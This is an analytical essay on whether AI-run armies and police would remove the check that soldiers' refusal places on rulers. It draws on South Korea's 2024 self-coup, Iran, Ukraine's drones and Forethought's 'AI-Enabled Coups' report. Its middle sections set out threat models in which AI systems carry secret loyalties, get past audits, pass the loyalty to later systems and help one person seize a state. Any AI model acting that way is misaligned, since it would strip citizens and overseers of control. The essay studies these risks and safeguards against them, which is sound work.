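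If the guards had been machines, the result would have depended on whose orders they were programmed to follow. Yoon's powers passed to an acting president on the day of his impeachment. Machines programmed to obey the holder of the office would then have obeyed the acting president, perhaps more reliably than human bodyguards who had grown loyal to Yoon. But if they had been programmed to obey Yoon personally, the court could not have enforced its judgment. A constitution therefore needs to settle, before a crisis begins, whom a machine force must obey.

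In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his defence minister to 30 years. Both Yoon and the prosecution appealed. The prosecution wants the death penalty, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which relays a Korea Herald report. The five senior commanders received between nine and 18 years.

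A separate case concerns drones that flew over Pyongyang in October 2024. Prosecutors say Yoon ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, while his lawyers call them a response to balloons from the North. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23. The flights went ahead, unlike the removal of the legislators. A secret operation needs fewer people, and they know less about its purpose, so they have less reason to refuse.

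The sentences give future officers a strong reason not to join a self-coup, but their effect on officers who have already joined one is less clear. If Colonel Cho goes to prison, an officer who has already sent his troops out may conclude that stopping halfway will not keep him out of prison.

### Iran, where enough men fired

In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The government's street cameras did not prevent the protests. The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that the government survived through "extreme violence", using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias.

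They write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". This is an estimate, not a body count, and can serve at most as an indication of scale. The comparison with South Korea doesn't depend on it, because even a tenth as many deaths would mean that a great many men had fired on crowds or helped others to do so.

A crowd many times larger than the one in Seoul failed where the smaller one had succeeded. One likely reason is that officers in the two countries expected different consequences for disobeying. A Korean officer who stalled at 11 p.m. could hope that the legislature would prove him right by morning and that the courts would protect him later. An Iranian officer who refused to fire had no independent legislature to back him. He could expect punishment if the government survived, and if it fell he might have to answer for what he had done in earlier crackdowns.

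The foreign militias are more relevant to the dependence argument. Like the empires that recruited outsiders as enforcers, Iran's leaders may have doubted that their own men would fire, or simply wanted more men. Either way, they needed thousands of people willing to shoot, and had to keep them paid, supplied and loyal.

Machines would probably not have changed who won in Iran. But with them, the government could have owed less to foreign fighters and had less reason to fear that its own troops would refuse orders the next time. The possibility of refusal can restrain such a government even when nobody refuses, because its leaders must work to prevent it, though this did not help the people in the streets in January.

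### Counting defections

Two cases are too few to establish how often soldiers refuse orders or how much it matters. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the violent ones.

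Part of their explanation is that soldiers and police find it harder to attack a large, peaceful and varied crowd, which may include their own relatives. Campaigns that won over members of the security forces succeeded much more often than those that did not.

This association does not show that defection caused the success. Soldiers also abandon governments they expect to lose, and in those cases the expected victory causes the defection. A very large protest movement may also cause both separately, by persuading soldiers to defect and by closing factories and ports. Researchers can adjust for the size of a campaign and the type of government, but they cannot measure who officers privately believed would win.

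Replacing soldiers with machines run by AI would save many governments if desertion by soldiers brings governments down, but few if soldiers only desert governments that are already falling.

In Seoul, at least one refusal helped cause the attempt to fail, though this doesn't show how common such refusals are. Colonel Kim first refused the helicopters 23 minutes after Yoon's announcement, when nobody could have known who would win, so he wasn't joining the winning side. His refusal came before the vote and helped make it possible. The withdrawal after 1:02 is weaker evidence, because by then the troops could see that the attempt was failing.

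Later nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of those since 2010 had succeeded. Governments may have become better at keeping their forces loyal, or movements may have become worse at building the broad support that wins soldiers over. The decline began before any government had an automated army, so this check can weaken without automation.

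### How strong a check

Refusal by human troops is an unreliable check on a government. It failed in Iran. In South Korea it was partial, and several of the men who refused are now in prison for what they had done earlier that night. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription does not make refusal reliable either.

But a self-coup has to succeed at many steps in a row, so a few refusals in the right places can stop it. Most of the Korean police and several army corps obeyed, yet Yoon failed because an air controller, some lawyers and a handful of field commanders delayed the operation for long enough. The delay mattered only because 190 legislators used it to meet at one in the morning. In a country without a legislature willing to do that, the same delay might have achieved nothing.

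So automation would remove the most protection where soldiers are most likely to refuse. A dictatorship that already has enough men willing to fire would gain some security and save some money, but a democracy would lose a safeguard that its constitution may never mention. It might not notice the loss until a president gave an order like Yoon's. Law-following AI might restore the safeguard, but developers would have to deliberately build it to question orders, as Colonel Kim did when he asked what the flight was for.

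## Ukraine's drones: how far machines can replace soldiers and police

Premise 3 of the dependence argument is that AI can do the work of the people a ruler now needs. Ukraine is a good test case for soldiers. Its army is much smaller than Russia's, so it has spent years using machines to do soldiers' jobs wherever it could.

Drones now cause most of the deaths and injuries in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). For September, the General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or wounded beyond recovery, and attributed 32,739 of them, or about 70 per cent, to drones. These figures come from Ukraine, whose units have a reason to overcount because each verified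 hit earns them points they can exchange for equipment. But each hit also has to appear on video, and Latvia's intelligence service gives a similar estimate, attributing 70 to 80 per cent of the war's deaths and injuries to drones, according to the Hungarian news site hirado.hu (2026).

Killing on this scale takes many drones. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). It has also begun to build ground robots. The army received about 15,000 between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and the defence minister planned to deliver 25,000 more, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset (2026).

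### Carrying supplies and holding ground

Most of soldiers' work is something other than killing, such as carrying food and ammunition to the front, bringing back the wounded, and occupying trenches to keep the enemy out. Aerial drones have made all of this far more dangerous, because their pilots can easily spot and hit a vehicle within about 20 kilometres of the front. Ukraine therefore sends ground robots, small vehicles on wheels or tracks that a person steers from a distance.

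These robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October, the vast majority simple supply runs. Assaults are much rarer, and in September UNITED24 Media still counted them only in dozens. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes some 9,000 missions in March as armed operations, but Verkkouutiset describes them as supply and evacuation.

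The most famous assault took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Several robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a Russian position while an aerial drone bombed the path ahead. A pilot several miles away controlled the machines throughout. One robot exploded and the others waited. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and walked to the Ukrainian lines. The Ukrainian commander called it the first time machines had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, but *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes this claim as hard to corroborate.

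Robots have also had some success in defence. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that a single robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025, although soldiers had to service and reload it every 48 hours. He argues that robots still can't replace infantry. When small groups of Russians slip into a town, for example, soldiers have to clear them out and hold the ground. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist quoted by Kottasová and colleagues, also expects robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support.

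A larger attack in October 2026 may have failed. Russian sources claim that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against positions near Lyman and that Russian drones stopped them. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), and it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry also took part.

The unit behind the Kharkiv assault aimed to replace up to 30 per cent of personnel in the hardest sectors with technology during 2026. Even if it succeeded, people would still do most of the work in the places where robots are most useful.

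### What the software does

In a drone attack, a person or software has to fly the drone to the right area, find a target, decide to strike it, and steer the drone into it. Software has made the most difference to the last step.

Most attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, who sees through the drone's camera. Russia jams these links by transmitting on the same frequencies, and a drone often loses contact just before it hits. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a target lock. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the software keeps steering towards it even if the link fails. According to The Decoder, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones can then do what used to take eight or nine. One company sells a suitable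 module for $50 to $100.

The Vietnamese outlet VTC News describes a case near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Two pilots attacked a warehouse with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both drones down. A third pilot locked a Bumblebee drone on to the building and handed control to its software. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the building. At the start of 2026, however, drones that people steer all the way still caused most of the casualties.

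Software can help with the earlier steps too. Some drones navigate without a pilot or satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. CSIS found that software could recognise vehicles and soldiers from about a kilometre away in combat.

Ukraine forbids AI to make the decision to strike. The drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky has described one exception, a test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Ten drones flew to the front and then switched to a mode in which they attacked whatever they found, without any link to a person. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to RBC-Ukraine. The evidence is thin, because there is no video of the attack and Kokhanovsky wasn't there. He also says officials and manufacturers are discussing whether to relax the ban, according to the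 Ukrainian broadcaster TSN.

Russia seems to have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to such a system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kostenko (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash" had claimed a few days earlier that Russia was already using autonomous drones there on a mass scale, but that is one man's assessment. CSIS had found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently find, select and attack targets, but the July attack suggests that this is no longer true.

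At least on Ukraine's side, people still take part in the decision to strike mainly because a rule requires it, and the government could change that rule. Software can already attack everything in an area regardless of who is there, but it is much less able to tell a fighter from a bystander.

Jamming pushes both armies towards autonomous drones, which can fly without a radio link to an operator. But without that link, nobody can call a drone back, which is a reason for caution. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own might develop a fault and endanger its own side or civilians. He expects to see human operators for some time. Ground robots are even harder to control by radio, because hills and vegetation block the signal.

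A ruler using drones against his own citizens would need autonomy less, since protesters rarely have military jammers. He could keep a human pilot for every drone, and if he removed the pilots, it would be because they might refuse orders.

### The people behind the machines

Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces, told *The Economist* that his units make up 2 per cent of the armed forces' personnel and cause more than a third of Russian losses. In an army of a million, 2 per cent would be 20,000 people. If they could cause a third of the enemy's losses, a ruler might need far fewer soldiers.

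But Brovdi's figure, which makes his own units look good, leaves out most of the people they rely on. The Bumblebee attack took a pilot and a navigator for a single drone, while a second drone filmed the result. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, so somebody has to keep charging, repairing and replacing them. Infantry keep Russian troops away from the pilots, and factory workers build the drones.

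Some of the people a drone army needs work abroad. Ukraine's Hornet drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal made by the American company SpaceX, and Russia's Molniya drone, used over Zaporizhzhia, contains a computer module from Nvidia. Latvia's intelligence service concluded that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side, and that Western military and political support is therefore decisive. Relying on drones might reduce a ruler's fear of his own soldiers while making him more wary of foreign suppliers.

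The number of operators will probably fall. Kokhanovsky's company is developing an air-defence system in which two people would supervise 64 interceptor drones. By the company's own forecast, this would cut the staff required by 70 to 80 per cent, though an operator would still have to approve each strike. Better guidance also saves labour, because a crew that needs two drones to hit a target instead of eight can attack more targets in a day.

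An army can also lose machines faster than it replaces them, and then people have to do their work again. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that this has forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the General Staff's separate count for the whole period since 2022 is only 3,213.

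Refusal works differently when fewer people are involved. In Seoul, officers could stall because nobody at the top knew exactly what each of them was doing. Ukraine's army records every successful ground robot mission in its software and awards points for it, so a commander could quickly see which crew had stopped running missions. But a skilled drone crew is harder to replace than a squad of conscripts. If a few thousand specialists ran most of a country's weapons, a refusal by a few hundred of them might matter a great deal.

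### Why arrests are harder than killing

Police use robots and drones mainly to see from a distance and keep officers out of danger. Drones search for missing people and film crowds. In Chula Vista, California, police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 so that officers know what to expect before they arrive. Bomb squads have used robots for decades.

Results are mixed when police use robots for more than this. In 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had fatally shot five officers. In 2023 New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station. It couldn't climb stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it within months.

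The Dallas robot only had to get close to the gunman. To arrest him, it would have had to disarm him, hold him while he struggled, and get him to a cell alive. A machine that makes arrests also has to pick the right person, and a mistake matters more on a city street than on a battlefield that civilians have mostly left.

Searching a house is difficult for similar reasons. A robot would have to open doors and drawers, move furniture, and recognise something its owner had carefully hidden. A camera can do part of a patrol officer's job by watching a street, but much of an officer's value lies in what people tell him, and witnesses who fear or hate the police don't come forward.

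Parts of crowd control are easier to automate. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on crowds at the Gaza border in 2018. Drones can scatter a crowd with gas, but they can't carry away people who refuse to leave. Police officers can also see when a crowd is about to panic, give it room, and adjust how hard they push.

Machines that could have done what Yoon wanted in Seoul are therefore harder to build than they may have seemed. He wanted soldiers to drag the legislators out of the chamber. Robots like Ukraine's could have blown open the door or killed the people inside, but they could not have carried out 190 struggling politicians unharmed. A president with only such machines would have had to choose between threatening a massacre and letting the vote go ahead.

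The two Russians who surrendered near Kharkiv show that robots can take prisoners, but this worked only because the soldiers expected to die otherwise and walked into captivity themselves. Policing this way would mean threatening to kill people to enforce anything from a curfew to a tax bill. Some rulers might accept that, but they would lose the milder kinds of force that let a government restore order without turning bystanders against it.

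### Can machines hold a population down?

Even very capable police robots might not be enough to rule a country. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* doubted that robots could convince a conquered people that their government was legitimate, and argued that guerrillas have made occupations very expensive. A state that can defeat another country's army may therefore still gain nothing by invading. Drones can destroy buildings and kill people, but they can't make anyone willing to work for the occupier, and a modern economy needs willing workers.

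The commenter applied the same reasoning to rulers at home. A government may know exactly who opposes it and still lose by killing them, because the killings can turn a protest into an insurgency and force the government to occupy its own country. He guessed that governments lose such struggles between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, which would be a large risk to take to break up a protest. He gave no source for the estimate, but his argument depends only on the risk being serious.

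Another commenter replied that modern wars are rarely about occupation, and that a state can be satisfied with destroying its enemy's factories, missiles and air defences and then leaving. This may describe some wars between states, but it does not apply to a ruler trying to control his own country, who has to stay and govern it and can't simply destroy its industry.

A better answer is that a ruler with automated mines and factories needs only to keep people away from them. The war in Ukraine makes part of this believable, because drones have made a strip of land 20 kilometres deep almost impassable for ordinary vehicles, and a ruler might do the same around a mine. But mines and factories are still far from running without people, who build Ukraine's drones and robots and are needed at every stage of supply. As another commenter pointed out, the argument depends heavily on how many people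 manufacturing still needs.

The first commenter replied that insurgents could keep attacking a mine unless the ruler killed or expelled the people living near it. A ruler unwilling to do that would do better to bargain and give them something in return for leaving the mine alone.

Cheap drones strengthen this argument because insurgents can use them too. If a guidance module costs $100, a government can't count on being the only side that has one. To keep drones from insurgents, it would have to control the trade in parts as well as policing the streets.

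But frightened people often obey a government they consider illegitimate, so the commenter moves too quickly from a lack of legitimacy to mass killing. Hungary's communist government lasted another three decades after Soviet tanks crushed the uprising of 1956, though few would say the tanks had persuaded anyone that it was legitimate. It also relied on informers and police, and it later made life more comfortable to keep people quiet. Machines could create much of the fear, but a government that wants to rule by fear without killing indiscriminately has to know whom to threaten, and it can't learn that by flying drones over a crowd.

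A ruler willing to kill indiscriminately would not need to know. But even Iran's government needed the survivors of January 2026 to go back to work, though a ruler with automated mines and factories would not need survivors to work.

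## Forethought's scenario of a coup carried out with AI

Nobody could seize a country with Ukraine's drones and robots alone, because too many people have to steer, repair and supply them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that with machines that didn't need those people, a small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy. The report concerns premises 4 and 5 of the dependence argument, which are that AI will obey whoever commands it and that a few people can hold that command.

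Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI. A plotter might start out wanting only somewhat more power, or come to believe that someone worse will take over if he doesn't. They argue that AI would give more of these leaders the opportunity to seize power, but make no claim about how many would try.

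### Three risk factors

The simplest danger is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. In the rush, developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

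Nobody in this scenario has planned a coup. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want AI that obeys them, and it is hard to specify what it should do instead. People want AI to respect the law, its instructions, social norms and morality, which sometimes conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also have too little information about its situation to judge what to do, and people could give it a false account of recent events.

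An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. It would appear to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. This would be very difficult to arrange today. Researchers have trained AI systems to deceive their users, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Doing the same to a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The risk grows once AI systems do the research that produces new AI systems. An executive who controlled them would need no human accomplices, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army deployed machines that had it. Detection methods will improve too, but Davidson and colleagues fear that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data.

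The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use AI that is better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. Rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier. Forethought cites Cottier and colleagues, who expect the largest training run to cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the companies' work into one project for security reasons. Each company will probably bar most employees from using the most dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, few employees will need access.

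The evidence for this concentration is mixed. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups produced all the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups produced the later ones. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so poorer competitors can often match the leaders' results a year or two later. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both trends but think the pressures towards concentration are stronger.

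They also think the risk factors reinforce one another, and illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The United States merges its frontier AI work into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a secret loyalty to Reeves into every later system. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because no other organisation's AI is nearly as good. The armed forces deploy the systems, and when the president moves towards a war, Reeves takes power and the generals can't override them.

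Reeves needs no soldiers, but much has to go his way. There must be only one AI project, its director must have the power to dismiss staff who might object, every audit must fail, and the armed forces must rely on his systems throughout. A second supplier of comparable AI might have stopped him.

### Why a small force can be enough

Davidson and colleagues say that past coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI research, found this hard to believe. He asked how a third of an army could defeat the other two-thirds.

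Davidson's answer comes from *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their own countrymen, and if there is a struggle they want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. If most of them come to believe that a coup has succeeded, it will succeed even if most would have preferred the old government, because finding out what the others really think is dangerous. Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI systems, arguing that if 10 per cent of a military's systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough to carry out the coup.

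But the comparison with past coups is weaker than it looks. A small force can tip a human army because soldiers are uncertain and afraid. Machines don't worry about ending up on the losing side, so the behaviour of the other 90 per cent would depend on their training. If developers had trained them to defend the legislature, a small force would face a majority that it might deceive but could not intimidate. If developers had trained them to stand aside whenever the law was unclear, as a cautious designer might prefer, a small force could succeed more easily than it could against people.

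Established democracies have had very few military coups. In the American case, Davidson attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If robots replaced those soldiers, the protection would disappear unless somebody deliberately built it into the robots. The Constitution's framers did not have to consider a robot army that simply obeyed the president. Davidson isn't confident that American law would forbid one, although he thinks it would violate the Constitution's intention.

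Self-coups are a more familiar danger. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He also mentions Hungary, where the government gradually removed checks on its power. Leaders who do this need many helpers and have to give them a justification they can accept, which AI officials would not need.

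A new ruler also has to keep the country running. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Soldiers can take over the capital, but they can't do everybody else's job. Sufficiently advanced AI might do those jobs, and then a general strike would be much less effective. The ruler could then replace even his closest allies, leaving them with no lasting reward for helping him take power. Some might refuse to help if they foresaw this.

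### What the scenario presupposes

The scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, as well as robots that can do a soldier's physical work. Davidson and colleagues say these capabilities are far beyond those of the AI that existed when they wrote.

To show how large an AI workforce could be, they estimate how many copies of a human-level system one company could run in 2030. They take the computing power that the largest AI company might have by then, about 10²³ operations per second, and divide it by what a human brain uses. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the company could run between

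10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

and

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies.

Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. The calculation assumes that AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and the top of its range is ten thousand times the bottom. Even so, it makes it believable that one company could command more mental labour than a government employs. The calculation doesn't cover physical labour, for which the report relies on Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and might one day cost less than $1. Lower costs would help a plotter only if the robots could do the work, and Ukraine's ground robots still can't clear a town.

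The coup also requires governments and armies to have put AI into important positions. AI systems with open or secret loyalties are harmless to the state as long as they only write software. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to automate for fear of falling behind their rivals, and expect a war or the threat of one to cut short the usual checks.

Davidson and colleagues see a serious risk from executives and senior officials even if several companies have similar AI, but they think the danger is significantly greater if one project is far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A competitor four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was when ChatGPT came out. Even if progress were slower, a government could create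 a wide lead by closing down the competition.

Some versions of the scenario require less than this. A president with a robot army openly loyal to him needs only robots that work and the political strength to decide whom they obey, not brilliant strategic advice or better AI than anybody else has.

### When such AI might arrive

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They also cited a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers' combined median forecast ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

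Forecasts from 2026 are hard to compare because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, AI would be able to complete tasks roughly six to eight times longer each year, and would soon complete projects that take people months.

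The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about a demanding kind of artificial general intelligence that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

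Neither forecast gives a date for a coup. The AI Futures Project's trend could continue for years without any army buying a robot soldier, and the institute's definition leaves out physical work, which is most of what soldiers do. AI could therefore be able to do the strategy and hacking in the scenario well before it could replace an army. Until then, a plotter with excellent advice from AI would still need people to carry it out.

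### Making a dictatorship permanent

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version that requires much less. A dictator who already controls the state could cement his power by building an automated army and police force to suppress uprisings. He would not have to seize power, act in secret or lead the world in AI. He could wait and buy the machines after another country had developed them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare copies of a regime's loyal AI to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and political institutions last for centuries because people could copy them unchanged. New officials and soldiers interpreted those texts in each generation, but a regime could keep the same AI officials and soldiers.

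Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of this kind of takeover, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps, and that he sometimes feels a bit hopeless about preventing it. His main suggestion is to alert the people in those countries who still have some power. They have a strong motive to listen, because a general or party official whose support the dictator needs can bargain with him, but will have nothing to offer once machines do the same job. However, each of them would have to oppose the dictator before the machines arrived, when doing so is dangerous and the threat still seems remote.

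This version is more plausible than a coup by a company, but it would change less at first. Iran's government has shown that a dictatorship can use human troops to survive mass protests. Automation would matter more over the following decades, when an ageing ruler would normally have to worry about his generals and his successor.

### Rivals with AI of their own

If AI helps people trying to seize power, it should also help those trying to stop them. Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI. Exclusive access is dangerous because the group's opponents would lack comparable AI.

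Having equally capable AI would not protect a president's opponents if the president's AI controlled the weapons. Davidson told AXRP that the opponents could not install their own software on robots that the government owns. Their AI could analyse the situation and recommend a response, but it would have no authority to act. A legislature could get excellent legal advice from its AI and still have no way to enforce its decisions.

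This reply is good once the robots are in service, but weaker before then. While the army is buying the robots and somebody is writing their instructions, opponents with good AI could find the dangerous clause in a contract or challenge it in court. Davidson similarly thinks that officials involved in buying the machines and setting up their software would have a better chance of interfering than commanders in the field.

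### Armies that test and divide their systems

Davidson acknowledged in the AXRP interview that armies do not buy one computer program and let it run everything. He expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and he describes robots replacing soldiers one for one only to simplify the argument. A company that wanted secret control of such an army would have to preserve that control through all the design work, while military contractors reviewed the designs and security officers looked for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible.

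The company would also have to worry that somebody might keep a copy of the model and test it five years later with a method that did not exist when the company built it.

Filan suggested that an executive might also hesitate because, having successfully trained an AI system to deceive everyone else, he would have to wonder whether it was deceiving him too. If he then helped it to take over the army, he might be giving it control of the country. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders have and could avoid training the system to pass them. But he accepted that this fear would make an executive slower to push AI into the armed forces, and that a company whose systems ran only half the army might not be able to carry out a coup.

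These obstacles apply mainly to secret loyalties. A president can publicly demand obedient machines and claim to be exercising a lawful power, so no test would reveal anything that people didn't already know. Buying robots from five manufacturers doesn't help much either if all five train them to obey the president. Armies that divide their systems to guard against faults and spies would also have to divide command of them to guard against the president. Presidents have less reason to want that, and it would make the army slower in a war.

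### Weapons that take time to build

A private company that tried to build a robot army would need factories, materials, suppliers and time, and somebody would notice. Even Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, has needed many months to build up its stock of ground robots.

Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could speed up weapons research and remove the need for employees who might alert the authorities. They warn that a factory for civilian drones or robots might switch to military ones quickly and discreetly, so they want governments to supervise factories according to what they could make. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further, suggesting that a company at the technological frontier could build an automated army from scratch very rapidly, because AI and robots would by then have greatly sped up industry.

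This is the most speculative part of the argument. When Filan asked whether somebody with exclusive access could succeed without first getting loyal AI into existing institutions, Davidson said it was unclear and depended on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. For at least the early years of advanced AI, somebody seems much less likely to build a secret private army than to misuse one the state has built.

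Public knowledge of the state's robot army would offer little protection against a coup. Taxpayers would fund the army, newspapers would report on it, and most people would think it was there to defend them. People could know how many robots it had and still not know whom the robots would obey in a crisis.

### A warning that could justify centralisation

Publicising the danger might make it worse. If people believe that the head of an AI company could overthrow the government, the government has a strong reason to take control of the company. That would give the most powerful AI to a head of state who already has the army, and heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

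Davidson came close to this objection in the AXRP interview. He agreed that a leader would want to prevent a coup by a company if one seemed plausible, but he sees this as secondary to the leader's wish to centralise power. When Filan asked about a single government project, Davidson said a carefully designed one could make a coup less likely than it is now, because very little restrains the heads of AI companies and no explicit rule stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards. He thinks several competing companies under strict regulation would be safer still.

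Davidson and colleagues give reasons to avoid centralising AI development in a single project. No outsider would have AI good enough to check the project's work, the government and army would depend on one supplier, and without competitors the project would have little incentive to share its best systems. They accept that centralisation might reduce other dangers, because developers would no longer be racing each other and the technology would be easier to protect from foreign theft. They therefore advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce those dangers, and to coup-proof any plan for it.

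In theory, this answers the objection, since nobody who accepts the whole argument would give a president sole control of AI. But a government could accept only the part about companies. A central project's safety depends on careful design, and a government that wanted the project for its own power would have the least reason to design it carefully.

### Davidson's 10 per cent

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain at least some influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He reasoned that if each of those two steps had a 40 per cent chance, the result would be around 10 per cent, though the exact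 product is 16 per cent.

While explaining this, Davidson began to think that the number should be higher, because a president might succeed where a company failed. The two steps apply mostly to a coup by a company. A president wouldn't need secrecy but would have to win a public fight over whom the machines obey, and Davidson didn't estimate how likely a president would be to win it.

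## Gradual Disempowerment: a slow loss of citizens' bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how citizens could lose their influence over the state without anyone seizing power, or even wanting that result. Governments would give AI more and more work because it was cheaper or better than people, and would come to need people less.

People influence a government deliberately when they vote, but also just by being useful to it. A government that needs their labour, taxes and cooperation has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

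### From payrolls to elections

The process starts in companies. Firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that don't, so AI takes over more of the work. For over a century, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output. That share would fall, and the money would go to whoever owned the AI.

Governments now gain from good schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If most tax revenue came from AI profits, governments would have more to gain from power stations and data centres than from schools.

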